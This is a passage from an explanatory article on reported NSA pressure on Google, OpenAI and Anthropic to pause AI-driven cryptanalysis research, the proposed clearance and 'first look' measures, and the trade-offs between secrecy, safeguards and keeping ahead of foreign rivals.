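The dispute soon extended from these findings to the research itself. On 6 December Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of the two said Anthropic's pause began in October. Google's work had nearly stopped in November.

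The NSA was also considering US security clearances for AI company researchers who do sensitive cryptographic work, a "first look" for the agency at important findings, and limits on customers' use of models to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

A first look would formalise what Anthropic and OpenAI did in this case. Requiring clearances would be a much bigger change, because AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified them. If clearances had been required, Anthropic might not have been able to consult HAWK's European designers as freely as it did.

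Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the government was right to decide who sees such work and when, and called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI put more weight on the risk of falling behind. They note that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two positions are compatible because a government can control publication without stopping research, although the reported pause did stop research.

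The harm from a pause depends on how far ahead the American companies are. One of the sources told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates hold for cryptanalysis, a pause of that length uses up most of the time defenders would have had to find weaknesses first. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

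Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. But cryptographers also use these models to test new designs and check other people's claims. The companies' description would still allow work on candidates such as HAWK. However, a technique developed on a candidate may also apply to an algorithm in use, so the companies will have trouble blocking attacks on widely used cryptography without obstructing research on candidates.

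In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs, and eventually failed. People wanted to use that software, and copies spread easily. Research with the strongest unreleased models is easier to control because only a few companies have them, but this will last only until models that anyone can download are able to make the same discoveries.
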